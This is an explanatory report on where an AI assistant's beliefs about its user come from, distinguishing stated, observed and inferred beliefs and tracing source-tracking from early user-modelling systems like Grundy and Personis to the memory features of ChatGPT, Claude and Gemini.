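# Tracking the source of an AI assistant's beliefs about its user

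## What does an assistant believe about its user, and where can those beliefs come from?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now carry information about a person from one conversation into the next, and use it to tailor answers such as recipes, travel plans and explanations of medicines. A *user belief* is anything an assistant treats as true of its user, whether it is stored in a list the user can open or only shows in how the model answers. An assistant's *user model* is the set of all its beliefs about one user. "Belief" here means whatever the system relies on when it answers, and leaves open whether a machine believes things the way a person does.

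Suppose a user who has asked for gluten-free recipes before asks an assistant for a gluten-free loaf to bake for Saturday. The assistant concludes from these requests that the user has coeliac disease, a disorder in which eating gluten, a protein in wheat, barley and rye, damages the gut. It then keeps wheat out of every recipe and adds warnings about shared toasters. The user may have the disease, or may eat wheat and be baking for a regular dinner guest. If the system keeps only the sentence "User has coeliac disease", nobody reading it later can tell that the user never said so.

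### Where a belief can sit

The simplest source of these beliefs is the conversation in progress. A language model reads the exchange so far before it writes each reply, so it still has the user's own words about Saturday, at least until the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), calls information held during a single task *working memory* and distinguishes it from *factual memory*, the knowledge a system records from its dealings with users and its surroundings.

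Factual memory about a user is usually kept in a *memory store*, a file or database outside the model. Software picks entries from the store and adds them to the text the model reads in a later conversation, without changing the model. Hu and colleagues describe this cycle with three operations. Formation, *F*, selects material *φ* from a conversation and turns it into candidate entries. Evolution, *E*, fits the candidates into the store *M* by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and dropping entries that seem useless. One round of writing to the store is *M*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*F*(*M*ₜ, *φ*ₜ)). Retrieval, *R*, later fetches the entries that suit the current request.

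*Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a design that keeps full conversation logs alongside "memory facts", short statements about the user's background, preferences, plans and past. Each fact has an identifier, a type, a count of how often it has come up, and a list of the sessions it came from. A language model extracts the facts every few sessions. Once 50 new facts have accumulated, it merges those that are similar in meaning and close in time, and keeps their session lists in the merged fact.

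*Consolidation* is the step in which a model rewrites conversation into short stored facts or summaries. *RecMem* (2026) applies the word to the whole process from raw interaction to long-term storage, while Hu and colleagues use it for merging redundant entries. The wider sense is more useful here because the wording can change at any point in that process. A request for one gluten-free loaf may be stored as "User follows a gluten-free diet" and, after a merge with older entries, become "User has coeliac disease". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) calls the step "a lossy rewrite of the memory store" that drops useful details and introduces spurious rules. Its experiments followed agents learning from their own attempts at simulated household, shopping and science tasks, so they bear only indirectly on facts about users. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026)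 reports a closer case, in which extraction turns a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated assertion. Listing the sessions a stored fact came from helps a little by showing where to look, but doesn't show whether the user said it or the model concluded it.

A belief can also exist in the model's internal state without being written down. As a network reads text, it computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*, which may encode a model of the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a user model with *probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from the activations. On the open model Llama-2-Chat, their probes recovered a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models had written the conversations while playing users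 of a given age or income, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier that only counts short runs of words and letters scored 0.92 to 0.98 on them. The attributes could be predicted from the text alone, so the probe scores neither establish an internal user model nor rule one out.

Better evidence comes from changing the model's internal state and observing its answers. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a vector of 128 numbers to carry a model's beliefs about a user from a copy that reads the conversation to a copy that does not. When they shifted that vector in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance from male to female, 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about that attribute changed, against 13% for a random shift of the same size. Answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. In one illustration,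 lowering the inferred income shifted travel recommendations toward cheaper options. Holmov and colleagues stress that they are studying who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. An assistant with an empty memory store may still answer the baker as though the baker had coeliac disease.

### Stated, observed and inferred

An assistant's belief about its user is *stated* if the user said it about themselves. It is *observed* if the system recorded it from what the user did, such as which questions they asked or which device they used. It is *inferred* if the system concluded it from stated or observed evidence, or from what is typical of similar people.

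In the bread case, the user states that they want a gluten-free loaf on Saturday, and the assistant observes their earlier requests for gluten-free recipes and infers coeliac disease. The observed belief needs narrow wording, such as "has asked for gluten-free recipes", because "eats gluten-free" is already an explanation of those requests, and cooking for a guest or a partner would explain them just as well.

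Recent systems make roughly this distinction. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that watches a person's screen and writes statements about them. They separate its observations, defined as "factual records, not inferences", from its propositions, which are assumptions it constructs from those records. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe two hops. The first extracts explicit facts from a user's messages, and the second draws conclusions from those facts. In their example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has not mentioned her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her general health, but a model can plausibly guess all three.

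Both schemes put what a user said and what a user did in the same category. In the worked example from Monteiro and colleagues, the observations include that the user asked for help editing the note, which is something she did, and that she woke up with a fever again, which is something she said. The difference matters when a belief turns out to be wrong. A statement can be false because the user was mistaken, joking or lying. A log of requests avoids those errors but shows only conduct, so the system has to guess the motive, and someone else may have been using the account. Every statement is also an event in the log. "The user wrote that she had a fever" is observed and close to certain, while "she had a fever" is stated and depends on her being accurate and sincere.

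### Borderline cases

Real conversations blur these categories, most often because the assistant has supplied some of the content itself. Suppose it asks, "Since you have coeliac disease, should I leave out oats as well?" and the user types "yes". The user has only answered the question about oats. The assistant assumed the disease, and a user who is in a hurry, or baking for a guest who has it, may not correct the assumption. The belief that the user has coeliac disease is therefore still inferred. If the assistant had asked, "Do you have coeliac disease?", the same "yes" would make the belief stated, though in the assistant's words. The store needs to keep the question along with the answer, because a bare "yes" means nothing without it.

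The assistant's own suggestions cause similar trouble. For example, it proposes a buckwheat sourdough, the user replies "sounds good" and changes the subject, and a week later the store contains "User wants to learn sourdough baking". The assistant observed only that the user agreed once, perhaps out of politeness, and the wish is at most an inference from that. Because later conversations draw on the store, the entry can prompt more sourdough suggestions and more polite agreement, which then looks like new evidence.

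When a user quotes someone else's remark about them, it counts as the user's own claim only if the user endorses it. "My sister thinks I'm coeliac" reports the sister's opinion, and an assistant that concludes the user has the disease is inferring it from that opinion. "My doctor says I'm coeliac" has the same grammar, but most people who say it also mean that it's true, so treating it as hearsay would be pedantic. Text that a user pastes in for editing is harder to attribute, because the "I" in it may be someone else.

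Account data can be stated, observed or inferred, depending on how the system got it. A home town that the user typed into a profile form is stated, even though it appears in no conversation. If the system works out the town from a network address, the address is observed and the town is inferred. This lookup is so routine that it is easy to forget it is an inference, but it gives the wrong town when the user connects through an employer's network in another city.

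An assistant can also guess from group averages, as when it takes the baker to be a woman because it associates baking with women. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek et al., 2025) studies how such stereotypes affect what language models take a user's demographic group to be. These guesses are inferred, and they differ from ordinary inferences only in how much they rely on knowledge of other people rather than on what this user says and does. Every conclusion from evidence relies on some such knowledge. For example, how strongly a request for a gluten-free recipe points to coeliac disease depends on how common the disease is and how often people without it ask for such recipes.

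### Source, confidence and whether a belief is still current

*Confidence* is the probability (or a coarser label) that a system assigns to a belief being true. It varies among both stated and inferred beliefs, and some stated beliefs deserve less confidence than some inferred ones. A user who says they have coeliac disease may be saying so because it gets more careful answers than "it's for a guest", or may have diagnosed themselves wrongly. Someone who chats for an hour in fluent Portuguese can almost certainly read Portuguese, even though they never said so.

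A small study by Shaikh and colleagues provides some evidence that inferred beliefs about a user can be reliable. Their system attaches a confidence score to every proposition it infers. After seeing a wedding invitation on screen, it gave 1.0 to the proposition that the user was invited and 0.4 to the proposition that the user needed to buy or rent a suit. In a test on email, 18 participants judged the system's conclusions about them. On average, they rated 76% of all propositions accurate, and 100% of those with the highest confidence.

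A belief can also be well founded and correct when stored, then become false later. *STALE* (2026) treats the user as a set of attributes, such as health, location or way of commuting, whose values change over time. The assistant never sees these values directly, but each message is evidence about some of them. A belief is the assistant's current best understanding of an attribute. Users rarely announce every change, so someone who has moved house may just start asking about different bus routes. Shaikh and colleagues handle such changes with a decay score, separate from confidence. In their examples, "is a Ph.D. student" scores 1.0, meaning it goes stale slowly, and "is debugging a memory leak" scores 0.6.

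For the baker, the properties come out as follows.

| Belief | Source | Confidence when stored | Current a month later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a gluten-free loaf for Saturday | Stated | High | No, Saturday has passed |
| Has asked for gluten-free recipes before | Observed | Near certain | Yes, as a fact about the past |
| Has coeliac disease | Inferred | Modest | Yes, if it was ever true, since the disease is lifelong |

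If the user later mentions the guest, the system must drop its belief that the user has the disease but keep its record of the requests. It can do this only if it tracks which beliefs were based on which.

### How people keep track of sources

People also have to judge where their beliefs came from, and they often get it wrong. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for the mental processes by which a person judges where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework for studying these processes. Its central claim, as Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia article, is that a memory typically carries no tag that gives its source, so people judge the source from the memory's features. A memory with many sights and sounds suggests an event they witnessed, while one with traces of their own thinking suggests something they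 imagined. People usually make the judgment quickly, but they take more time and care when a mistake would be serious. Because the features of real and imagined events overlap, the same process that usually gets the source right also produces the errors.

Some of those errors resemble the ones in the bread case. People who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it, mistaking their inference for a statement. In experiments by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, which Johnson and Mitchell also describe, people later remembered information from questions about an event as part of the event itself, as with the leading question about oats.

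Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the framework to AI in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. They argue that systems which store memories as plain text lose the cues that source monitoring needs, making observed evidence hard to distinguish from inferred content. For example, a model might observe "User wants a gluten-free loaf" and infer "User has coeliac disease", but store both in the same form. The model may have fewer cues than a person, who can at least consider how vivid a memory is. However, a database can store a label for each memory's source, which human memory lacks.

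Some languages build such a tag, which linguists call an *evidential*, into their grammar. According to Aikhenvald's *Speaking about knowledge* (2023), more than a quarter of languages are known to have evidentials. In Tariana, an Arawak language of north-western Brazil, a speaker who says that the dog bit the man must add a suffix showing how they know (Aikhenvald, *Evidentiality*, 2004). Tariana has five of these markers: visual, nonvisual (heard, smelt, tasted or felt), inferred, assumed and reported. "Inferred" requires visible traces of the event, whereas "assumed" covers reasoning and common knowledge without such traces. This is much like the difference between an assistant's conclusion from a user's own requests and its guess about bakers in general.

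Aikhenvald insists that the markers indicate source and have no direct connection with truth or reliability. A speaker can lie by choosing the wrong marker. In some languages a marker also expresses some doubt, as the reported form does in Estonian, but in Nhêengatú, another Amazonian language, the reported form does not. English speakers tend to miss this because the usual translation, "they say", adds a doubt that the original may lack. The label "inferred" in a list of memories could easily mislead readers in the same way.

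Even a grammar with five fixed categories has borderline cases. When telephones reached the Tariana in the 1990s, speakers marked what they learned by phone as nonvisual. By 2012, a man who used his mobile phone every day was marking what he learned in a call as visual. He told Aikhenvald that he had talked to the woman on the phone as if he saw her. Older speakers without their own phones still use the reported form for calls and WhatsApp messages. None of these speakers leaves the marker out. Tariana speakers feel its absence as a gap, and when they speak Portuguese, which has no evidentials, they add phrases such as "I saw" or "they recounted" about once a paragraph.

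## How did earlier user-modelling systems record the reasons for what they believed?

Programmers began attaching sources to beliefs about users long before language models existed. Kobsa's *Generic User Modeling Systems* traces the field of *user modelling* to the late 1970s, and in part to the computer scientist Elaine Rich. Her program and several later ones recorded *provenance*, meaning where a belief came from and how the system produced it. They differed in who could read that record and in whether they stored conclusions or only the evidence for them.

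### Grundy's four-part records

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels as a librarian might to a stranger. Long questionnaires annoy people, and Rich cites psychological research suggesting that people describe themselves unreliably. Grundy therefore asked new users for a few words about themselves and filled in the rest from *stereotypes*, collections of traits that tend to occur together. Stereotypes were activated by events called triggers, such as a user giving the name "John", which activated MAN. Activating SCIENTIST also activated EDUCATED-PERSON.

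Grundy stored each belief as a record with four parts: an attribute, a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1000, and the stereotypes or inferences that justified the value. The rows below come from Rich's example of a user who had told Grundy that she was a feminist and an intellectual. Numerical values run from −5 to 5.

| Attribute | Value | Rating | Justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | female | 1000 | inference from a female name; WOMAN |
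| Politics | liberal | 910 | FEMINIST; INTELLECTUAL |
| Piety | −3 | 423 | WOMAN; FEMINIST; INTELLECTUAL |
| Romance | 3 | 696 | WOMAN |
| Suspense | 0 | 100 | ANY-PERSON |

Grundy raised a rating when stereotypes agreed and lowered it when they conflicted. The FEMINIST stereotype alone predicted liberal politics with a rating of 700, which rose to 910 when INTELLECTUAL made the same prediction. FEMINIST also predicted a piety of −5 with a rating of 800, but the other stereotypes predicted different values, so Grundy stored an average weighted by the ratings and cut the rating to 423. The ANY-PERSON stereotype supplied cautious defaults with ratings so low that almost any other evidence overrode them.

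The justifications make it possible to catch a bad rating. Grundy gave the user's gender the highest certainty rating on the scale, but the last column shows that it had worked this out from her first name, so the belief is inferred in the terms used here.

Rich's sample dialogue shows what Grundy itself did with these records. A user called John Greene described himself as humorous, Jewish and eccentric, among other things. From "Jewish", Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions. To find a book, it randomly picked an attribute with a distinctive value and a fairly high rating, gathered books that suited that attribute, and compared each with the whole profile. It started from Greene's supposed politics and chose *Earth Angels*, a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. It then described the book by the features it expected him to like, including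 its liberal politics and its concern with man's relationship to God.

Greene answered that the book didn't sound good. Grundy still had a record of its reasons for choosing it, so it asked about them in turn, roughly from the least certain to the most. It asked whether the depth of the characters had put him off, then the amount of romance, then the politics, and he typed "no" each time. It then asked whether he wasn't interested in the relationship of man to God, and he typed "no" again. That answer showed which belief was wrong, so Grundy corrected it and stopped asking.

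Grundy had no way to tell why the prediction had failed. "Jewish" might be a poor trigger for the stereotype, the stereotype might make a poor prediction, or Greene might simply be an exception. In such conflicts, Grundy lowered the ratings of everything involved, and it raised them whenever a prediction came true. All users shared the stereotypes, so one reader's correction slightly changed the program's guesses about the next. Grundy also updated the predicted values with the formula *v*ₙₑw = (*c* · *v*ₒₗd + *v*ᵢₙfₒ) / (*c* + 1), where *v*ᵢₙfₒ is the value that the new evidence suggests and a large constant *c* keeps the change small. Rich would have preferred to give the old value more weight as evidence for it built up, but she considered storing the amount of evidence behind every prediction too much overhead. She points out that the rating is a poor substitute for this amount, because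 a well-documented tendency in half of a group gets a lower rating than a thinly documented one in 80% of it.

Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They said they might like 72% of the books it chose using their profiles (102 of 141) and 47% of those it chose at random (54 of 114). This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of choosing books by profile, because Grundy also used the profiles to choose which features of a book to mention, but chose those features at random for the random books. Users also didn't have to read the books before judging them. A smaller result is more relevant to the ratings. Grundy inferred that ten users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and was right about nine. Three separate stereotypes had led to the wrong inference about the tenth. Their agreement may have been weak evidence, because a few words from that user could have activated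 all three.

### Keeping the evidence and deciding later

Grundy used its justifications to find its own errors. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, wanted users to be able to read such justifications. She calls a user model *scrutable* if the person it describes can see its contents and the processes that produced them. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) presents programming tools built around this idea. Kay and her colleagues used them to make a film adviser and several coaches for people learning a text editor.

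The um toolkit stored attributes and values, as Grundy did, but attached a list of evidence for and against each one. According to Kobsa, um recorded the source, time and type of each piece of evidence. The five types were observation, user input, stereotype activation, rule invocation and "told to the user". User input corresponds to this report's "stated" category, and stereotypes and rules both produce inferences. "Told to the user" covers information that came from the system itself. A coach that has just explained a command has some reason to think the user knows it, though less than if the user had typed the command unprompted. An assistant could use the same label to avoid mistaking its own earlier suggestion of sourdough for a baker's interest in it.

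Kay kept these types apart because users who can edit their own models can introduce errors, by accident or on purpose. In *Learner Control*, Kay argues that a teaching system should be able to distinguish beliefs based on what a learner volunteered from those based on watching the learner solve problems. The system can then accept both without treating a student's opinion of their own algebra skills as a test result.

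Personis, a server for user models that Kay, Bob Kummerfeld and Piers Lauder presented in 2002, takes the idea further by storing no conclusions. Its documentation, Personis' *Introduction*, describes two operations. *Tell* adds an item of evidence, with its source, type and time, to the list for one component of the model, such as the user's location. *Ask* computes a value when an application needs one. A filter first removes any evidence the application has no permission to see, and a *resolver* then turns the rest into an answer. A resolver may apply a simple rule or an elaborate probabilistic model, and the application may choose among the resolvers the system allows. Different resolvers can turn the same location evidence into a room number, coordinates or "at work".

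Suppose Personis had a component for whether the gluten-free baker has coeliac disease, and its only evidence was three observed requests for recipes. A recipe application could use a resolver that returns "possibly" on any evidence, because leaving out wheat does little harm. A pharmacy application could use one that counts only the user's own statements, which would return "unknown". When the user mentions the guest, the system adds that to the list, and both applications get a fresh answer at their next query, with no stored conclusion to withdraw. Other toolkits of the 1990s stored conclusions and used *truth maintenance*, a way of finding and resolving contradictions among them.

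Some interpretation still happens before anyone queries the user model, because somebody has to decide that a request for a recipe belongs under coeliac disease. The label "explicit" is also only as reliable as the program that assigns it. Applications can distort the evidence by writing their conclusions back to the model. If the recipe application adds "avoids gluten for medical reasons" as a new item, the next resolver may count the same three requests twice.

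### What users could see

*The justified user model* (1994), one of Ronny Cook and Kay's papers on these displays, describes the model in its subtitle as both viewable and explained. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, illustrates the aim with Jane, who reads a personalised newspaper and wonders why it has recorded that she likes films about the dolphin Flipper. The system should be able to show her the value it holds for that interest and what contributed to that value. She may have given high ratings to several children's films about animals, or ordered some from an online service that passes its records on.

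There is less evidence about whether people used such displays. Kay reports that experiments with the text-editor coaches suggest an association between the user model and learning more, but keen learners may be more likely to open their model and may have learned more anyway. Kay expected people to look at their models seldom, perhaps at the end of a learning activity, and to go for very long periods without taking any control, but she thought they should be able to take control when they chose to.

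Users also need to understand the display. Kay gives the example of a learner who finds "minuend" in their mathematics model. A learner who doesn't know that this is the number from which another is subtracted can't judge whether the system is right about them, however complete the evidence. A large model also needs an overview so that users can find questionable entries. *A scrutable adaptive hypertext* (2006), a University of Sydney thesis, focuses on these displays. It presents and evaluates graphical tools that let readers inspect and control how a hypertext has adapted to them, and gives guidelines for designers.

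### Statements that carry their own explanation

Personis stores its reasons in one place, which applications query. In the mid-2000s Dominik Heckmann, a German computer scientist working on user models that many devices could exchange, put the reasons into each statement instead. A statement records the user, the attribute and its value, along with its source, the method that produced it, the evidence, and a confidence. For a statement about the baker, the source might be a recipe assistant, the method an inference from past requests, the evidence three dated messages, and the confidence 0.3.

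Separate fields for source and method improve on Grundy's single list of justifications, because two statements from the same recipe assistant may deserve very different treatment if one repeats the user's words and the other is a guess. The format also suits exchange between systems, where different programs may keep conflicting fragments of a user model. The *DASUM proceedings* list the resolution of such conflicts on the workshop's agenda. A program that receives two contradictory values can choose between them more easily if it receives the complete statements, because it can then compare how each value was obtained. Comparing confidence values needs more care, because 0.3 from one program may not mean the same as 0.3 from another.

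### Lumière's probabilities

Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, focused on estimating probabilities. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that monitored people's work in the spreadsheet program Excel and estimated what help they needed. It used a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which each link carries the probability of one variable given another. Experts supplied the probabilities by hand, and the model covered about 40 kinds of problem.

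Such a network can represent competing explanations for the same behaviour. In one fragment, a user who stops after a burst of activity may need help or may have been distracted by something unrelated. The user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect the probability that they need help. Grundy had no comparable mechanism. An assistant that modelled the baker this way would include "is cooking for a guest" as another possible cause of the recipe requests, so a mention of the guest would lower the probability of coeliac disease without a special rule.

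The calculation follows Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, where the observations *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are independent once the need *g* is known, P(*g* | *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) is proportional to P(*g*) × P(*e*₁ | *g*) × … × P(*e*ₙ | *g*). Suppose a user is equally likely to want help with charts or with sorting, and repeated visits to the chart menu are three times as likely if they want help with charts. After those visits, the probability that they want help with charts is 0.75. Lumière also reduced the weight of older evidence, in some cases with a half-life measured in user actions.

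The figure 0.75 does not show that it came from a menu. Lumière's developers could watch the stream of events, the observations derived from it and the changing probabilities in separate windows. Users saw a list of suggested help topics ordered by likelihood, and could set how probable a need for help had to be before a suggestion appeared unasked. Horvitz and colleagues describe nothing that would have told a user why a topic ranked first.

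The project's preparatory study suggests that an explanation is worth including even with a suggestion that disappears after a few seconds. Experts in another room watched the screens of Excel users with different levels of skill and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. Even when the advice was wrong, users often took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this to mean they had guessed the user's goal correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind. Over time the experts learned to write "if you are trying to do x, then…", which let the user see the assumption and reject it.

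Lumière also kept a lasting profile of each user's competence, based on the tasks they had completed and the help topics they had read. Microsoft left this profile out of the Office Assistant, an animated product derived from the research and shipped in January 1997. The Office Assistant covered thousands of goals, but more shallowly than the prototype, and used only the user's most recent actions. It also lacked the prototype's rule for offering help unasked when a need was probable enough, and it gave users no explanation of its beliefs about them.

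### Why these designs did not spread

The reusable toolkits found few users, even among researchers. GUMS, the first general user-modelling system (1986), never ran with an actual application. Kobsa, who co-developed the toolkit BGP-MS, writes that it seems to have been the only one of its kind used outside the institution that built it, and that there were few reports of extensive use. He says that developers mostly chose features from intuition and their own experience, without thoroughly reviewing what applications needed. They wanted systems that could reason about complicated beliefs in any domain. By the mid-1990s, interest had moved to personalised websites and learning environments, which needed much simpler reasoning.

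Later commercial systems personalised without recording reasons. Online shops compared a customer's purchases and clicks with those of other customers and recommended what similar people had chosen, a method called *collaborative filtering*. Kobsa explains that this was appealing because step-by-step reasoning is bad at predicting choices that depend on taste, such as music, clothes and the books that Grundy recommended. Shops also needed software that worked for first-time visitors within minutes and kept running under heavy traffic, and the academic toolkits did badly at both. Kobsa notes that a system that goes straight from behaviour to recommendation has no explicit belief it can reuse for another purpose. This also means that users have no explicit belief to correct.

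Later methods made user models still harder to read. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) reports that by the late 2010s nearly all important work in the field relied on deep neural networks. Recommenders commonly represent a person as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers with no obvious individual meaning, and seldom show it to that person.

The effort of building scrutable models was another drawback. Kay concedes that ordinary software is already hard to build, that commercial developers prefer to spend their time on attractive displays, and that a control nobody uses is "bloatware". She presents these as likely problems but doesn't measure them. The sources explain quite well why industry chose other methods, but not how many people would have looked at a well-made display in a product they used every day.

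### What language models change

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the embedding that represents a user with a short text that the user can read and rewrite. One model writes the text from ratings and other behaviour, and another makes recommendations from the text alone, so anything the user deletes stops affecting the results. The system can also explain a recommendation by citing the sentence that led to it.

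In one invented example, a user has rated nine films, including *The Shawshank Redemption*, which they liked, and *Saving Private Ryan*, which they didn't. The system writes that the user likes films about prison and dislikes films about the Second World War, and recommends two prison dramas. The user removes both claims and explains that they dislike violence unless the film looks as good as one by Quentin Tarantino. The new recommendations include *Roman Holiday* and *No Country for Old Men*. In a second example, about events, the system notes that the user likes beer events, and the user adds that they brew their own beer, a reason that no rating could have revealed.

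This design removes the need for hand-built attributes. Grundy had a vocabulary of 153 words by the end of its trial, and someone had to link each one to stereotypes. Lumière's experts had to estimate probabilities for every problem they covered. A language model can interpret "unconventional" without such preparation, and it can describe a belief in words its user knows, which avoids much of the "minuend" problem. The design also makes it practical to use reasons that nobody anticipated, such as the home brewing.

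A readable profile does not ensure that users will check it. Radlinski and colleagues say that the profile must be short, that correcting it must take minimal effort, and that results must improve quickly enough to reward the user for trying. These aims conflict with keeping evidence, since every source added makes the text longer. Their sample profiles contain no sources, whereas Grundy would have named the stereotype behind an inference. The profiles are also written in the first person, so "I don't like… movies about World War II" reads like something the user said, although the system inferred it from a single film. Once the user has edited the text, their own sentences and the system's remaining guesses appear in the same voice.

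## What do today's assistants store about their users, and how much of it did the users say?

ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini store much of what they believe about a user as ordinary sentences, an approach Radlinski and colleagues proposed. Users can read and correct many of those sentences, but it is harder to find out whether a sentence repeats the user's own words or records a model's guess.

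### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

ChatGPT's first memory feature was a list of notes called *saved memories*, which launched in April 2024, according to OpenAI's post *Dreaming*. The model wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes went out of date, and the model missed much of what users mentioned in passing. In April 2025 OpenAI added *dreaming*, a background process in which a model reads past chats and works out what is worth knowing about the user. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a rebuilt version as the basis of ChatGPT's memory, though some users can still switch back to the list.

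A saved memory came from one moment in one chat, but a belief produced by dreaming may draw on many chats, and the model revises it over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip should be over. The user stated only a plan, and the model inferred from the date that the trip took place, which is wrong if the user cancelled. OpenAI presents the rewrite as a fix for stale memories, and it usually will be, but the new sentence looks just like something the user reported after the trip.

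OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes two places where users can check these beliefs. One is a *memory summary*, which gives an overview of what ChatGPT may use to personalise its answers. Users can highlight a passage and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but doesn't delete its source. The summary may omit details that seem less relevant or unsuitable, and details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

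ChatGPT may show a *Sources* panel below an answer that used personal information. The panel lists items that contributed to the answer, such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email, which the user can often open. OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". The panel also links sources to a whole answer, so it doesn't show which chat supports which belief. If ChatGPT leaves wheat out of a recipe because it believes the baker has coeliac disease, the panel might list the earlier chats about gluten-free bread. A baker who reread them could work out that they had never mentioned the disease. Someone who found the same belief in the memory summary would have more trouble tracing it, because OpenAI doesn't describe any link from a line of the summary to a chat.

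An assistant's answers give few clues about what the user actually said. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, ChatGPT steers a visitor to Singapore away from hawker centres, the city's crowded food halls, "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The visitor may have said this, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from an earlier request for a restaurant with proper tables.

OpenAI describes three evaluations of its memory systems, which test whether ChatGPT uses facts from earlier chats, follows preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and takes account of the time that has passed. None measures whether ChatGPT can tell where a belief about the user came from or how sure of it ChatGPT should be. As OpenAI describes them, the tests start from something true about the user and check whether the answer uses it well. A system that also invented a few beliefs would score lower only if those beliefs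 made one of the tested answers worse.

### The profile ChatGPT kept in 2025

The first version of dreaming produced a profile that sorted beliefs by origin more clearly than anything OpenAI now describes. Users could not open the profile at the time, but security researcher Johann Rehberger documented its contents in May 2025 in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He cautions that some details may be wrong, but he found much the same structure in two accounts.

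One section of the profile listed saved memories with their dates. Another described how the user liked to receive answers, under the label "assumed user preferences based on past conversations". A third held usage data, such as the user's device, account age and average message length, with a note that these data "may be imprecise and not user-provided". These three sections roughly separate stated, inferred and observed beliefs, but a saved memory could itself be a guess, and another section, of "helpful user insights", mixed Rehberger's name and city with judgements of his expertise.

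The preferences, the insights and a list of past topics also carried a confidence tag, which was "high" on every entry Rehberger saw. His first name had that tag, and so did the conclusion that his requests indicated "an analytical and structured problem-solving approach". Because the tag was always the same, it couldn't help a reader judge which beliefs were more likely to be true. One line of the usage data was more helpful because it gave a possible source of error, which a "high" or "low" tag would not. It placed the user in the United States and added that this might be wrong if, for example, the user was on a VPN, a service that can hide where a connection comes from.

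Some entries included the evidence behind them. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an entry from his own profile that described him as an avid birdwatcher with a fondness for pelicans. It listed conversations about pelican migration and wildlife spotting, but also pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios, all from June to October 2024. Because the evidence is listed, readers can see that some of it consists of jokes. The entry that placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, had stronger evidence, since he had "explicitly referenced" the town several times.

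Willison found the judgements in the profile better than he had feared, but he objected to losing control over the model's input. He could browse and delete the old saved memories, whereas the profile had affected ChatGPT's answers before he knew what was in it. For example, when he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, the picture also included a Half Moon Bay sign that he hadn't asked for.

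### Claude and Gemini

Claude's current memory is closer to ChatGPT's original list. Claude saves short files, which Anthropic calls topics, during the conversation. According to Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Claude decides what to save, but also saves things on request.

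By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. If Claude followed this rule strictly, it would never store the belief that the baker has coeliac disease. Users can turn the restriction off, and Anthropic's announcement of the new design, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives a gluten allergy as an example of what they might want Claude to remember. Each time Claude then saves something sensitive, a notice appears so that the user can review it. A baker who saw "has coeliac disease" moments after asking for a recipe would still remember what they had typed and would probably spot the mistake. No notice appears when Claude saves a wrong belief about a subject that isn't sensitive, such as someone's job or hobbies.

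Claude cites earlier chats when it searches them to answer a question, but Anthropic describes no such citations for the topics in Claude's memory. Deleting a conversation also doesn't remove the memories Claude formed from it. Under the previous design, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, Claude rewrote a single summary of the user's chats every day, and information from deleted conversations dropped out of it. Users can now correct entries one at a time, but they can no longer remove a belief by deleting the conversation it was based on.

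Gemini users can write memory entries such as "Remember that I don't own a car", and edit or delete them later. Gemini also keeps what Google calls "key details and preferences" from past chats. Another feature, Personal Intelligence, lets it draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube, Search and other Google services if the user connects them. Much of that material is observed, in this report's sense, because few people watch a video or take a photograph to tell an assistant about themselves.

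The connected apps hold far more than a model can read at once. A technical paper from Google describes "context packing", which selects suitable pieces of personal data and combines them in the model's working memory. A belief formed this way may last only while the model writes one answer. Personis worked similarly, but its evidence was already labelled with its source and type.

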